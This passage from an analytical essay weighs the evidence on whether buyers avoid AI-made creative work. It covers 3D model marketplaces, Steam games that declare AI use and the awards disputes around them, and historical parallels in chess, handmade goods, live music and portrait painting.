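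CGTrader says that listings grew by 18.5%. If that refers to the whole catalogue, new models made up about 16% of it by the end of the year. AI models were 17.6% of those new models, which would make them just under 3% of the catalogue, roughly in line with their 2.6% share of purchases. This estimate assumes that the catalogue held few AI models before the year began, and it ignores any extra attention that new models get. The growth figure might also refer to uploads alone, in which case the AI share of the catalogue is unknown. Either way, the published shares don't establish that buyers avoid AI models.

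AI's share of purchases also rose during the year, from about 1% to about 3.5%. CGTrader describes this as gradual, price-driven adoption. But the share could have risen without any change in buyers' attitudes, because the number of AI-generated models on sale kept growing.

The company's customer survey is more direct evidence of dissatisfaction. Among buyers of models for computer graphics, 20% had tried AI and found it not good enough, 7% used it only with heavy editing, and 5% said it worked well. Fewer than one in six of these AI users, then, said it worked well without qualification. The published wording doesn't make clear whether they had bought AI models or generated their own. Buyers of models for 3D printing were even more cautious. About 72% didn't use AI at all, and 4% said it worked well.

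Human sellers aren't necessarily doing well, however. CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026) describes significant drops on CGTrader and on TurboSquid, another marketplace. This could be consistent with CGTrader's report that buyers purchased 5.1% more models than the year before, because the average price fell by 9.7% and the number of listings grew by 18.5%. If that average is the price buyers paid, total revenue fell by about 5% (1.051 × 0.903 ≈ 0.949), and revenue per listing fell by about 20%.

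Cheap AI sales explain little of the fall in prices. They make up 2.6% of purchases and average 42% of the overall average value, so they would lower the average price by only about 1.5%. AI could still be hurting sellers in a way that marketplace sales data don't capture, if designers who used to buy a simple 3D model of a chair or lamp now generate one themselves.

### Whether quality, price or provenance explains the contrast

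The table sets the two marketplaces side by side.

| | Stock-image site | CGTrader |
|---|---|---|
| Period after AI arrived | 2023 and 2024 | June 2025 to May 2026 |
| AI share of new work | 36% | 17.6% |
| Cost of AI work | Same as human work | 0.42 times the average sale |
| Sales of AI work | About as often as new human images | 2.6% of purchases from the whole catalogue |
| What the buyer needs | An image that looks right | A file that works in other software or a printer |

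Price can't explain why AI work did better on the image site than on CGTrader. Buyers on the image site chose AI images that were no cheaper than human ones, while CGTrader's customers bought few AI-made 3D models even though these cost less on average.

Provenance would explain the contrast only if buyers of 3D models care much more about human authorship than buyers of stock photos do. That seems unlikely, since both groups mostly buy material for their own projects and few will know the maker's name. One possible difference is that some of CGTrader's customers make games and may worry about how players would react to AI assets.

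CGTrader has explained the weak sales of AI models in terms of both trust and quality. In its press release, the company called them a signal of how far buyers trust AI generation. Its chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, told 404 Media that what matters most is whether a model meets the required standard, regardless of who or what made it. She told Rogelberg that customers want very high quality and therefore tend to prefer human-made models "at least at this point". The company has a stake in how the sales are explained, because it earns money from human sellers and has partnered with the Chinese technology company Tencent on AI tools for designers.

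Usable quality is the explanation that best fits the evidence. A stock image only has to look right from the front, but a 3D model has to look right from every side, and a designer may need to bend it, light it or take it apart. A model for printing also has to be the correct size and have a surface without gaps, or the print will fail. CGTrader's buyers rank quality above price, and a model with a quality rating of 9 earns about seven times as much as one rated 5.

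There is similar evidence from Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists who did not adopt AI as their main tool after the launch of a leading image generator. Illustrators uploaded significantly less afterwards, while comic artists were less affected. The researchers attribute this difference to comics' need for a consistent style from panel to panel. The same fans presumably look at both, so how much they value human authorship probably doesn't explain the difference.

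Kim and colleagues also found that uploads fell most among illustrators who drew characters, such as Pokémon, that AI users had flooded the site with. The illustrators most exposed to AI began to avoid tags common on AI images and to draw a wider range of subjects. Sellers on the stock-image site similarly moved into niches. Both groups found work where AI competed less, but such work could become scarcer as generators improve.

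If CGTrader's customers avoid AI-made 3D models because the files don't work well enough, that reason will disappear once the files improve, whereas a preference for human makers would remain. CGTrader could test which preference its customers have by comparing sales of new AI-made and human-made models with the same category, price and quality rating. If the AI-made models still sold less often, buyers would probably be reacting to the label.

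### What auction prices can show

In November 2024, a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by the robot Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million at auction, according to Columbia Business School. This seems at first to contradict the experiments in which people thought AI art was worth less.

But an auction price depends on the two highest bidders, so a high price shows that a few wealthy people wanted the work very much, while an experiment usually reports an average. If 995 of 1,000 collectors would pay nothing for a picture and the other five would each pay $1 million, it would sell for $1 million, although the collectors would value it at $5,000 on average.

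Those people were probably paying for provenance too, since a buyer who only wanted the image could have bought a print for a few dollars. The portrait had a story because a robot artist made it when such sales were still unusual. Once robot portraits are common, a new one is unlikely to attract the same interest. An ordinary picture from an image generator has no such story, and anyone can make another like it.

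Auction records also leave out AI art that nobody has identified. Sellers have a reason to hide the use of AI when a label would lower a picture's value and to advertise it when their customers find AI exciting, so the AI works in the records are mostly ones for which the label was expected to help. In the 2023 experiments, researchers avoided this problem by assigning labels at random in an imaginary gallery sale, but nobody spent any money. A real gallery could avoid this selection problem and measure real spending by selling unsigned human and AI paintings of similar appeal with honest labels and recording what visitors paid.

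## AI in video games

Designers who buy 3D models seem to care mainly about whether a file works, but players may care who made the finished game. AI can produce a game's code, rules, pictures, voices, music or writing while people make the rest, so players can object to AI in one part and accept it in another. In the Reddit discussions that Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* describes, people generally viewed AI help with coding, debugging and temporary artwork more favourably than AI pictures or synthetic voices.

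The earlier value model extends to games if each part has its own provenance value. Suppose a player puts a value of 2 on human-made art, 1 on human voices and 0 on human code, and thinks each part has a 90% chance of being human-made. If she learns that AI wrote the code, the game loses no value for her. If she notices that AI made the art, it loses 2 × 0.9, or 1.8. She may then doubt the voices too, and if she lowers their chance of being human to 50%, the game loses another 1 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.4. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) reports this kind of suspicion in reviews on Steam, the main online store for PC games, where some players who spotted several AI-made assets began to question everything else in the game.

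### What developers must declare on Steam

Since January 2024, Valve, which runs Steam, has required developers to declare their use of generative AI. It rewrote the rule in January 2026, and developers now have to say whether they used AI to generate content for the game or its store page. GosuGamers quotes Valve's explanation that the rule concerns content that ships with the game and reaches players, such as artwork, sound, story and translation. Developers don't have to declare tools that only make their work more efficient, such as coding assistants.

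The form also asks about content that AI generates during play. According to PC Gamer, developers of such games must describe the guardrails that stop the AI from producing illegal material. Valve's *Content Survey*, a guide for developers, says that Steam doesn't accept games that generate adult sexual content live. Valve's staff compare the developer's answers with the game before release, but they can't always tell how a picture was made.

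Developers describe their AI use in their own words on a game's store page, and many descriptions are vague. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that the remake's notice indicated the game might include AI-generated assets that a person had then reworked, while the studio's public statement seemed to say the opposite. Store pages also use the same heading for a game with one AI painting as for a game in which AI generates all the characters' dialogue during play.

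By mid-2026, roughly one in three new Steam games declared AI use, according to *Three years of AI on Steam*, a census of 53,597 releases by the independent blogger fragwyz. In one week of June, 120 of just over 300 new games did so (PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review*). The share was lower at that month's Steam Next Fest, an event for demos of upcoming games, where 1,704 of 8,700 listed titles, or 19.5%, declared AI use (Çelebi, 2026, *Steam Next Fest sees one in five demos labeled for generative AI*).

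Games that declare AI use account for most of the recent growth in monthly launches on Steam. In fragwyz's data, launches without an AI declaration rose from about 1,030 to 1,320 a month over three years, while launches with one rose from about 13 to 530. Part of the apparent increase in AI games comes from changes in reporting, though. Among AI games with significant revenue, 22% added the declaration after release, often around the time of the January 2026 rewrite.

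### The posters in *Clair Obscur*

In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards, a prize for independent games, withdrew two awards from the role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its developer, Sandfall Interactive, had used AI images. The images were a minor part of the game. The A.V. Club reports that when the game came out in April, it included a pillar covered in posters with AI-generated text and pictures. GamesBeat reports that the studio replaced the AI assets with custom work within five days.

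The rules of the Indie Game Awards made any game "developed using generative AI" ineligible for nomination. When Sandfall's representatives submitted *Clair Obscur*, they agreed that the studio had used none. But in July the studio had told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that it used "some, not much", and on the day the awards show premiered it confirmed that it had used AI art. The organisers then gave the awards to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* for Game of the Year and *Sorry We're Closed* for Debut Game (Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur*).

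The organisers reached their decision because their rule covered how the studio made the game as well as what players received. Steam's current rule covers only what players receive. Steam's rule would have applied to the posters for the five days they were in the game, but probably not if the studio had replaced them before launch. The incorrect assurance also made the case worse. Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less for admitting they had used AI, and even less when somebody else exposed it.

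Other juries didn't treat the posters as a serious fault. The game won ten prizes at The Game Awards that December. In February 2026, after the dispute, it won five more at the D.I.C.E. Awards, including Game of the Year and Outstanding Achievement in Art Direction (Crecente, 2026, *Clair Obscur*). An academy within the games industry gives the D.I.C.E. Awards, so at least one group of experts honoured the game's art when the AI posters were public knowledge.

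The dispute is weak evidence about what players will buy. By December the game had been on sale for eight months, and most sales come soon after launch. Anyone who started playing after the first week never saw the posters, so the great majority of player reviews can't have been reactions to how they looked. Sales in the weeks after the withdrawal wouldn't show much either, because the game had just received a lot of publicity for winning ten prizes at a much more famous ceremony.

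### The voices in *ARC Raiders*

*ARC Raiders*, a multiplayer shooter by Embark Studios, is a better test because AI content stayed in the game while millions of people bought it. It came out in October 2025 with both recorded and text-to-speech voices, and its Steam page disclosed the use of AI. The game has sold more than 14 million copies and peaked at 960,000 simultaneous players, according to Unreal Engine, the maker of the software Embark used to build it.

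Players and voice actors repeatedly complained about the AI speech. Console & PC Gaming reports that they objected especially because people had to pay for the game. Embark later re-recorded some lines with actors. Its chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, said that "a real professional actor is better than AI" (ScreenHub's *ARC Raiders’ AI voice acting is being replaced by humans*). The studio still uses licensed text-to-speech for less important audio, such as the speech that plays when players point things out to teammates.

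The sales show that a game with AI voices can be a hit, but not that buyers were indifferent to the voices. Inverse suggests that players may not have cared, known about the voices, or understood the disclosure. Some buyers may also have disliked the voices but bought the game because their friends were playing it and no rival offered the same game with human actors. Nobody knows how many copies it would have sold without AI speech.

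### Whether games that declare AI sell worse

In *AI in Games*, Burton (2025) tried to estimate how many reviews a game would have received if its developer hadn't used AI. Steam doesn't publish sales, so analysts often use review counts as a substitute. Burton, who works for the market-data company Game Oracle, studied 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025 and counted the reviews each received in its first month. The table compares this study with fragwyz's census and Bazzaz and Cooper's analysis of 508,192 English-language reviews.

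| Study and measure | Games that declare AI | Comparison games | What the study adjusts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton: typical number of reviews in the first month | 4 | 7 | Nothing in these raw figures |
| Burton: rating, for games with at least 100 reviews | 84.6% | 88.3% | Nothing in these raw figures |
| Burton: reviews for similar games | 47 | 100 | Publisher, developer experience, type of game and release timing |
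| fragwyz: relative chance of reaching 100 reviews | 55 | 100 | Month of launch |
| Bazzaz and Cooper: reviews recommending a paid game | 78.9% | 86.9% | Price, by separating paid and free games |
| Bazzaz and Cooper: reviews recommending a free game | 50.1% | 83.1% | Price, by separating paid and free games |

Burton's adjusted figure, 53% fewer reviews, is the best estimate of lost sales because it accounts for developers' experience and whether they have a publisher. But Notebookcheck notes that the study couldn't cleanly measure budget, marketing or overall quality. Developers who can't afford an artist have a reason to use an image generator, and they probably can't afford much advertising either.

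According to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, Burton argues that a hidden factor could explain the 53% gap in reviews only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22%. If 22% is the factor's whole effect on a game, that is much too small to explain the gap. Even if every AI game had the factor and no other game did, AI games would get only 22% fewer reviews, not 53% fewer.

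Low budgets alone might explain the gap in reviews. Suppose, using invented figures, that a low-budget game gets a fifth as many reviews as other games, and that 80% of AI games have low budgets compared with 30% of the rest. AI games would then average 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of what a well-funded game gets, and the rest would average 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. That is a 53% gap with no effect from AI. The real imbalance in budgets is probably smaller after Burton accounts for publishers and experience, so budget and AI may each explain part of the gap, but how much each explains is unknown.

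Any part of the gap that AI does explain combines two effects. AI content may make a game worse, and the declaration may put people off a game they would have enjoyed. Burton set out to measure the total effect of using AI, so the study can't separate the two. The gap was larger for more accomplished developers and absent among low-quality games, where an obscure title might have had only two reviews to lose.

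Bazzaz and Cooper's study has a different weakness. It compares AI games with games tagged as using procedural generation, in which a program builds levels or worlds from a designer's rules. Players apply that tag themselves, mostly to games whose variety they enjoy, so the tagged games may be unusually popular. Across all reviews, 68.4% recommended the AI games and 86.3% the procedural ones. The gap is less than half as large among paid games. The researchers also fitted a model that accounted for price, how long reviewers had played, and whether the game was in early access (on sale before it was finished), but not for budget or developer experience. It gave an odds ratio of 0.63, which would lower a paid game's recommendation rate from 87% to about 81%.

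Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) are more optimistic in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*. In their sample, the median game with an AI declaration had 85.9% positive reviews, which they consider typical for Steam. This is close to Burton's 84.6%, so the studies differ more in what they compare AI games with than in the ratings they found for them. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI planning tools to game developers.

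### How much of the gap comes from open objections to AI

In Bazzaz and Cooper's data, only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and 49.5% of those recommended the game. Without these reviews, the recommendation rate for AI games would rise from 68.4% to 69.3%. Open objections to AI therefore explain about one point of an 18-point gap. The rest must come from players who disliked something else, who noticed poor work without blaming AI, or who disliked the AI but didn't say so.

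A smaller study also found only a weak link between declarations and complaints. In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words linked to the debate about AI. The rate was 22% for games that declared AI and 17% for games that didn't, but the difference could be from −3 to +13 percentage points. Only 19 games had no declaration. The search terms also included words such as "lazy" and "sloppy", which players used about bad games long before generative AI.

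Bazzaz and Cooper and their assistants read 600 reviews that mentioned AI. Many reviewers treated visible mistakes, such as hands with extra fingers, robotic voices or nonsensical translations, as a sign that the developer hadn't cared enough to check. Others objected on principle, including one who called a game nearly perfect but gave it a negative review because some of the set dressing was AI art. Such reviews are protests, so store ratings can reflect something other than enjoyment.

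Some reviewers accepted AI when it did a limited job. One approved of a developer who used it to sharpen original artwork. A few complained that a developer hadn't used AI, usually because the translation was poor. The sample can't show how common each view is, because the researchers set the share of negative reviews at 70% and took the most upvoted one for each game.

In fragwyz's census, AI art appeared in the declarations of 72% of 400 AI games that flopped, compared with 57% of 138 successful ones. AI voices and translation were each three times as common in the declarations of the successful games (24% against 8% for voices, and 18% against 6% for translation). Larger games have more dialogue and come out in more languages, so their developers have more reason to use AI for voices and translation. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI voices help to sell a game.

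### What developers and players say, and what players buy

Game developers have turned sharply against generative AI. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey of more than 2,300 professionals, which Madanamootoo and Alla summarise, 52% thought it was harming the industry, compared with 18% in the 2024 survey and 30% in the 2025 one. Only 7% saw a positive impact, down from 21% two years earlier. Meanwhile, 36% said they used AI tools in their work. These users and the critics could be entirely different people, although some overlap is likely.

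A March 2026 survey of 826 game industry workers covered what Steam should tell customers about developers' use of AI. According to PC Gamer, 51.9% preferred a checklist of how the developer had used AI, 28.4% a simple yes or no, and 13.7% a full description with every game. About 31% said their studio used generative AI to some extent and 66% said it didn't, but the sample leaned towards small studios. A checklist would help players who object to AI voices but not AI translation, because Steam's current free-text notices often don't make clear which of the two a game uses.

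Evidence on players' general attitudes is more limited. In a 2026 study of 142 American adults, Bazzaz and Cooper asked whether people felt differently about AI-generated and procedurally generated content in games. Those who did rated each type from very negative to very positive, and the researchers counted everyone else as neutral. Views of generative AI were clearly more negative. Some participants said procedural generation still took real work by programmers, while generative AI relied on art taken from others. The sample came from a paid survey site and is too small to represent players in general.

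Despite hostility to AI, people spend a lot on games that disclose their use of it. theGeek's *AI Isn’t Driving Players Away* reports the analyst Ichiro Lambe's estimate that such games earned about $660 million on Steam in a year. Lambe had counted 10,258 of them, about 8% of Steam's catalogue. In an earlier analysis, covered by PC Gamer, he noted that some vocal artists and players won't buy games with AI.

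Both can be true because a few hits earn most of the money. fragwyz estimates that the top 1% of games earn about 94% of revenue, and that the two best-selling AI games in a quarter often earn 45% to 79% of the total for all AI games. The $660 million therefore mostly reflects a handful of popular titles, many of which may use AI only for minor parts. The typical game sells almost nothing, with or without AI. The median game with any reviews earns an estimated $300.

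AI games' share of sales has grown from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026 because more of them are being released. Their chance of reaching 100 reviews, relative to other games released in the same month, hasn't improved in two years. Better AI models may not have had time to change this, since games often take years to make.

### Games that generate content during play

AI in a game can also respond to the player, which a finished picture or story can't do. Some of the reviewers in Bazzaz and Cooper's sample enjoyed AI as part of the play, such as in games where they could have open-ended conversations with it. One enjoyed a storytelling game in which an AI king mocks players whose stories bore him. Players seem to judge such a game by whether the conversation is fun, partly because no writer could have prepared a reply to everything they might say.

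Researchers are also testing games that players can change as they go. In *PATCH FIGHTER*, a language model changes the settings of a fighting game based on what players say. *Comparing Experiences of Speech-Driven Game Modification* (2026) compares people doing this alone, in pairs, and while watching two AI players fight. The ratings combine the pleasure of changing the game with the pleasure of playing it, so they can't show whether the changes improved the fights.

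Among about 9,400 Steam titles with an AI declaration, fragwyz found that games built around live generation were a tiny minority. Madanamootoo and Alla note that Steam's records can't be used to identify games that AI made from start to finish, because developers declare only that AI contributed. The sales figures for "AI games" therefore mostly cover ordinary games with some AI content.

A playable world model would change game design more fundamentally. It generates each new image from the previous images and the player's input, instead of running a program that stores the map and enforces the rules. To work as a full game, it has to keep track of what is behind the player and apply the same rules an hour later, so a convincing minute of exploration is only weak evidence that it can. Steam's data can't show how players judge world models either, and good comparisons with conventional games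 are missing.

### What blind tests have covered

The best evidence from blind tests concerns single levels. In *Playing the Imitation Game* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026), 142 American adults each played six short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* or the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. The levels came from a pool of 60, half made by human designers and half by six generators that researchers had developed. The generated levels were chosen at random from those that a player could finish and that had no obvious visual flaws.

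Players guessed the maker correctly 53% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. They often drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When one level had an enemy right beside the starting point, one player thought no human would design a game that way, while another took it for a human prank. People who played games every week or every day guessed less accurately than those who rarely played.

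Levels that players believed were human-made scored 3.72 out of 5 for fun, compared with 2.92 for levels they believed were AI-made. Whether a person or AI had actually made the level had no clear effect. In the statistical model, the coefficient was 1.54 for believing a level was human-made and 0.27 for the true maker, the latter with a margin of error of about 0.4. The true maker's effect could therefore be zero or up to about two-fifths as large as the link with belief.

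The link doesn't show that players enjoyed levels less because they suspected AI had made them. Their beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and many players explained their guesses by saying that a level was enjoyable, boring or frustrating, so enjoyment may have led them to assume a human maker, as with people's favourite pictures. The median playing time was also only 42 seconds, and the generators were research systems rather than the tools most studios use.

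There are no blind comparisons of whole games, and no comparisons of the same commercial game with human and AI versions of its art or voices. Whole games are hard to compare because they take many hours to play and differ in far more than their use of AI. Single parts would be much easier to compare. A studio could randomly assign players human or AI voices and compare how long each group kept playing. It could also vary whether players read a detailed AI disclosure before or after playing. Embark had both AI and human recordings of some lines in *ARC Raiders*, so it could have run this test with millions of players.

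## Chess, handmade goods and live concerts after machines improved

Video game players have had only a few years to get used to AI voices and artwork. Chess players have lived with machines that outplay them for about two decades, and weavers, potters and musicians began competing with machines much earlier. Their experience can show whether people keep paying for human work once a machine does it better or more cheaply and, separately, how many people still earn a living from that work.

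### Chess after the engines

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. In 2006 another champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program that anyone could buy. Chess programs, called engines, have improved so much since then that a free one on a phone now plays far better than any person.

People still play chess. Chess.com, the largest chess site, had 1 million members in 2010, 10 million in 2014 and 100 million in 2022, according to its page *Chess Stats*. By the end of March 2026 it had more than 252 million, according to the company's *The Board Report* (2026). Many of those accounts must be dormant, since an average of 9.7 million users were active each day that quarter, less than 4% of the total. But daily use had risen by 17.7% in a year.

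Most of these players seem to want a human opponent, even though a bot of any strength is always available. They played 2.6 billion games in the quarter, or about 29 million a day. Another company update, *State of Chess*, counts 23 million games between two people on 17 February 2026. If the quarterly total includes bot games and that day was typical, about four games in five were between people.

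Engines can't be credited with much of this growth, which also owes a lot to the pandemic, popular streamers and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. But the figures show that losing to machines didn't put people off chess.

Audiences also prefer to watch people. The 2021 world championship match had a peak of 613,000 simultaneous viewers and 12.6 million hours of viewing, according to Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021). The 2023 match drew more than 11 million hours without Carlsen, the most famous player, the news site Chessdom reports. Engines compete in the Top Chess Engine Championship. About 229,000 users watched the first stage of its 2017 season, which lasted 24 days, according to Chessdom's *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership*.

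These figures measure different things but can be roughly compared. The number of people watching at once can't exceed the total number who watched, so the human match had at least 2.7 times as many viewers at its peak as the engines had in 24 days. The comparison somewhat favors the human match, because it was a final and chess had become more popular by 2021. The engine championship continues, and Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* describes a recent 100-game final between two programs that few casual fans could name.

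Prize money for the world title match has fallen since 1990, after inflation, even though the number of chess players has grown hugely. The current match, between Gukesh D of India and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, began in Geneva in late November 2026. FIDE, the international chess federation, required bidders to offer a prize fund of at least $2.5 million. The 2021 prize fund was €2 million, according to FIDE's *World Championship 2021*. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, which is worth more than $7 million today. Sponsors, politics and the players' fame all affect prize money, so engines may have had nothing to do with the fall. Players have gained other events, including a World Cup with a $2 million fund in 2025, according to The Bridge's *FIDE Chess World Cup 2025* (2025).

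Chess is an unusual case because spectators care more about who wins than about good moves, and mistakes make the result less predictable. World Chess reports that each player in the 2026 match earns $200,000 for every classical game won, and the players split the rest of the prize fund equally. This rewards decisive games, whereas near-perfect play mostly leads to draws. Engines even help the broadcast, because an on-screen bar shows who is ahead to viewers who couldn't work it out themselves.

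Correspondence chess, in which players take days over each move and are usually allowed to consult engines, has fared worse. Nearly all of its top games end in draws, and hardly anyone watches them.

Grandmasters never risked being replaced by machines in the way that illustrators do, because nobody needed chess moves for a purpose outside the game. A publisher who needs a cover or a company that needs a jingle can save money by using a machine, but a tournament organiser who replaced the grandmasters would have nothing to sell.

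### What people pay for a handmade mug

In *The Handmade Effect*, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) reported four studies of how people respond to products described as handmade or machine-made. The studies measured the effect of the label. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hand as Offense, Craftsmanship Uniqueness* that the earlier researchers counted a product as handmade if its seller presented it that way, however it was actually made.

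In a study described in the press summary *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), participants imagined buying a gift for someone close to them. They saw a list of machine-made items such as ceramic mugs, soap, leather goods and stationery, then pictures of handmade equivalents, some of which carried hearts or the words "made with love". Many people were willing to pay up to 17% more for handmade items, though nobody in this scenario had to buy the gift.

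Fuchs and colleagues attribute much of the effect to participants' sense that handmade products symbolically contain the maker's love. This helped explain the products' appeal even after the researchers allowed for other attractions. In handWERK's interview *Made with Love*, Schreier describes the reasoning that a craftsman must love the craft to have chosen it, and that this love passes through the hand into the product. He adds that buyers expect handmade things to be better made and more individual.

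Ratings of love have the same weakness as the ratings of authenticity in the story experiments, because someone who likes a mug may rate it highly on everything. Better evidence that love matters is that people preferred handmade products when buying for loved ones, but not when buying for someone more distant. If they wanted handmade mugs only because they thought them sturdier, the recipient should have made little difference.

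### Later tests of the handmade effect

Song, He and Jiang (2023), in *The negative handmade effect*, again found a preference for handmade products, but reversed it by making some participants feel that they lacked control over their lives. For example, some were asked to describe an incident they couldn't control. The other participants described an ordinary day or read about birds. Everyone then judged a handmade or a regular version of the same product.

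| Product and measure | Participants | Usual state: handmade / regular | Feeling a lack of control: handmade / regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, rating out of 9 | 209 | 6.15 / 5.21 | 4.31 / 5.23 |
| Woollen coaster, bid in Hong Kong dollars | 218 | 7.98 / 5.04 | 4.44 / 6.73 |
| Scarf, rating out of 9 | 220 | 7.08 / 5.83 | 5.03 / 6.07 |

Students could bid up to HK$20 of real money for a coaster, and anyone who bid at least a secret minimum bought it at the price they bid. Those in their usual state bid 58% more for the handmade coaster than for the regular one. But with about 55 students in each group, the true premium could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%, and the difference was only about 38 US cents. The group bidding on the regular coaster also heard nothing about how it was made, so part of the premium may have come from being told anything about the coaster's production.

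Song and colleagues think a handmade object feels as if it still partly belongs to its maker, which bothers people who want to feel in control. In a fourth experiment, 401 people saw an advertisement designed to make them feel less in control. They preferred a regular mug to a handmade one, but this preference disappeared when they could customise the mug with their own text and colours. The explanation is plausible, although all the evidence for the reversal comes from one team. The usual preference for handmade goods looks better supported, since it appeared in all three experiments that tested it.

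Other work suggests that the handmade label helps with some purchases and hurts with others. In a 2025 Queensland University of Technology study, described in QUT's *Made with Love*, the handmade story appealed to shoppers who considered a gift carefully but could put off those in a hurry. *Handmade vs. machine-made* (Fan, Lai and Keh, 2024) reports three studies which found that handmade gifts improved relationships because they seemed unique, an alternative to the love explanation. Shoppers also expect a handmade brand to have a small range, and they choose it less often when they want to explore a wide variety (*Handmade brands and product variety perception*, 2025).

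### Why a high price can go with a tiny market

Whether a 17% premium keeps potters in business depends on how much more it costs to make a mug by hand. Suppose a machine-made mug sells for £5 and a potter needs to charge £20. If every buyer would pay at most 17% more for the handmade one, or £5.85, the potter sells nothing.

Now suppose that 34 buyers in 1,000 would pay £25 extra for a handmade mug and the others would pay nothing extra. The average premium is still 85p, but the potter sells 34 mugs at four times the machine price. Machine-made mugs make up 96.6% of the mugs sold, and handmade mugs keep about 12% of the money spent (£680 out of £5,510). Someone who only compared shop prices would conclude that people in general value handmade mugs very highly, when only those 34 buyers do.

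A price premium is the extra amount that the remaining customers pay for each handmade piece. Market share is the fraction of all pieces sold that are handmade, and employment depends mostly on the number of handmade pieces sold. An experiment that reports only an average premium can't predict market share or employment, because it doesn't show how many people would pay enough extra to cover the difference in cost.

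Qin and colleagues quote an estimate that the world market for handmade products reached $830.4 billion in 2023. That would be between 1% and 2% of household spending worldwide, which is roughly $60 trillion a year. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as handmade.

Handmade goods can command high prices while making up a small share of what is sold. In Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*, Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni argue that the Industrial Revolution turned hand-woven textiles and handmade furniture into premium goods, and that AI is doing the same for human writing. They are right that such goods can be expensive now, but today's premium did not help the weavers who had to compete with power looms. Britain's cotton industry had about 240,000 hand-loom weavers in the 1820s and only about 43,000 by 1850. Their pay fell as well, because they were selling ordinary cloth that power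 looms also made.

Murray and Tersigni also discuss the economist Thorstein Veblen, who compared a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made copy in base metal. In 1899, he wrote that people preferred the silver spoon mainly because it was expensive and displayed the owner's wealth. If this explains part of the extra price people pay for handmade goods, that part depends on most people being unable to afford them, which limits how many makers it can support.

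### Live concerts beside recorded music

Recordings let people hear the best performers cheaply at home, yet concerts are a huge business. The record industry's trade body, IFPI, put worldwide revenue from recorded music at $29.6 billion in 2024. In the same year Live Nation, the largest concert promoter, took in about $23 billion from concerts, ticketing and sponsorship, more than three-quarters of that amount. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because IFPI counts what the record business receives and not everything listeners spend.

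Concert revenue doesn't measure how much more people would pay for a song because a human made it. Most recordings concertgoers could hear at home were also made by humans, often by the same performers. A concert adds the performer's presence, the crowd, the volume and an evening out.

Taylor Swift's Eras Tour gives a rough idea of how much more people will pay to see a performer in person. It sold about $2.08 billion of tickets to 10.2 million people, an average of $204 each. An adult ticket to the film of the tour cost $19.89 in American cinemas. Both audiences heard the same singer perform many of the same songs, and often sang along in a crowd, but the concert audience paid about ten times as much. Scarcity explains some of the gap, since a stadium has a fixed number of seats while a film can play on thousands of screens.

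In *ABBA Voyage*, which opened in London in 2022, a large audience watches digital versions of ABBA's four members perform with a live band. The members recorded the songs decades ago and performed the movements for the animators. The show's success suggests that people will pay for a concert even when the stars aren't there. It isn't evidence that they would pay for songs no person had made, since much of the audience had loved ABBA's recordings for years.

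A better test would have one band play AI-written songs on some nights and human-written songs on others, with honest advertising and the same ticket price. If both sold equally well, that would suggest the band's presence matters more to concertgoers than human songwriting.

Concert income has also become more concentrated among top acts. The economist Alan Krueger calculated in *Rockonomics* (2019) that the top 1% of acts took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 60% in 2017, so a musician who plays small venues can't infer much about her own prospects from stadium ticket prices.

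In the 1920s, cinemas employed musicians to accompany silent films. When films with recorded sound arrived, about 22,000 of these musicians in the United States reportedly lost their jobs within a few years. Audiences had bought tickets for the film, even though they could also see and hear the musicians in the room.

### Painted portraits and session drummers

Before photography, people who wanted a small portrait could pay an artist to paint a miniature. According to *Photography and Society*, by the photographer and historian Gisèle Freund, Marseille had four or five miniaturists around 1850, and the two best known each painted about 50 portraits a year. A few years later the city had 40 to 50 photographers, most of them working on portraits. Each made 1,000 to 1,200 pictures a year, at 15 francs apiece.

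Even if all five painters had been as busy as the best two and had kept every customer, they would have produced 250 portraits a year, compared with roughly 40,000 photographs. Their share of portraits would have fallen from 100% to less than 1%. Most of those photographs went to people who had never commissioned a painting, so the painters lost much less business than the photographers gained. In practice, many miniaturists lost their trade, and some became photographers. Painted portraits survived as an expensive choice for people who specifically wanted a painting.

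More people in Marseille therefore earned a living from portraits than before, but most of them used a different skill, and the number of painters fell. Much of the disagreement about AI and creative work comes from whether people count all the jobs in a business or only those that use the older skill.

Session players, whom producers hire by the day to play on other people's records, faced similar competition in 1980 from the Linn LM-1, the first drum machine to use recordings of real drums. With this machine and synthesisers, which could stand in for strings and brass, a producer could make a record with far fewer musicians. In 1982 a London branch of the Musicians' Union voted for a ban on such instruments, but the vote had no lasting effect.

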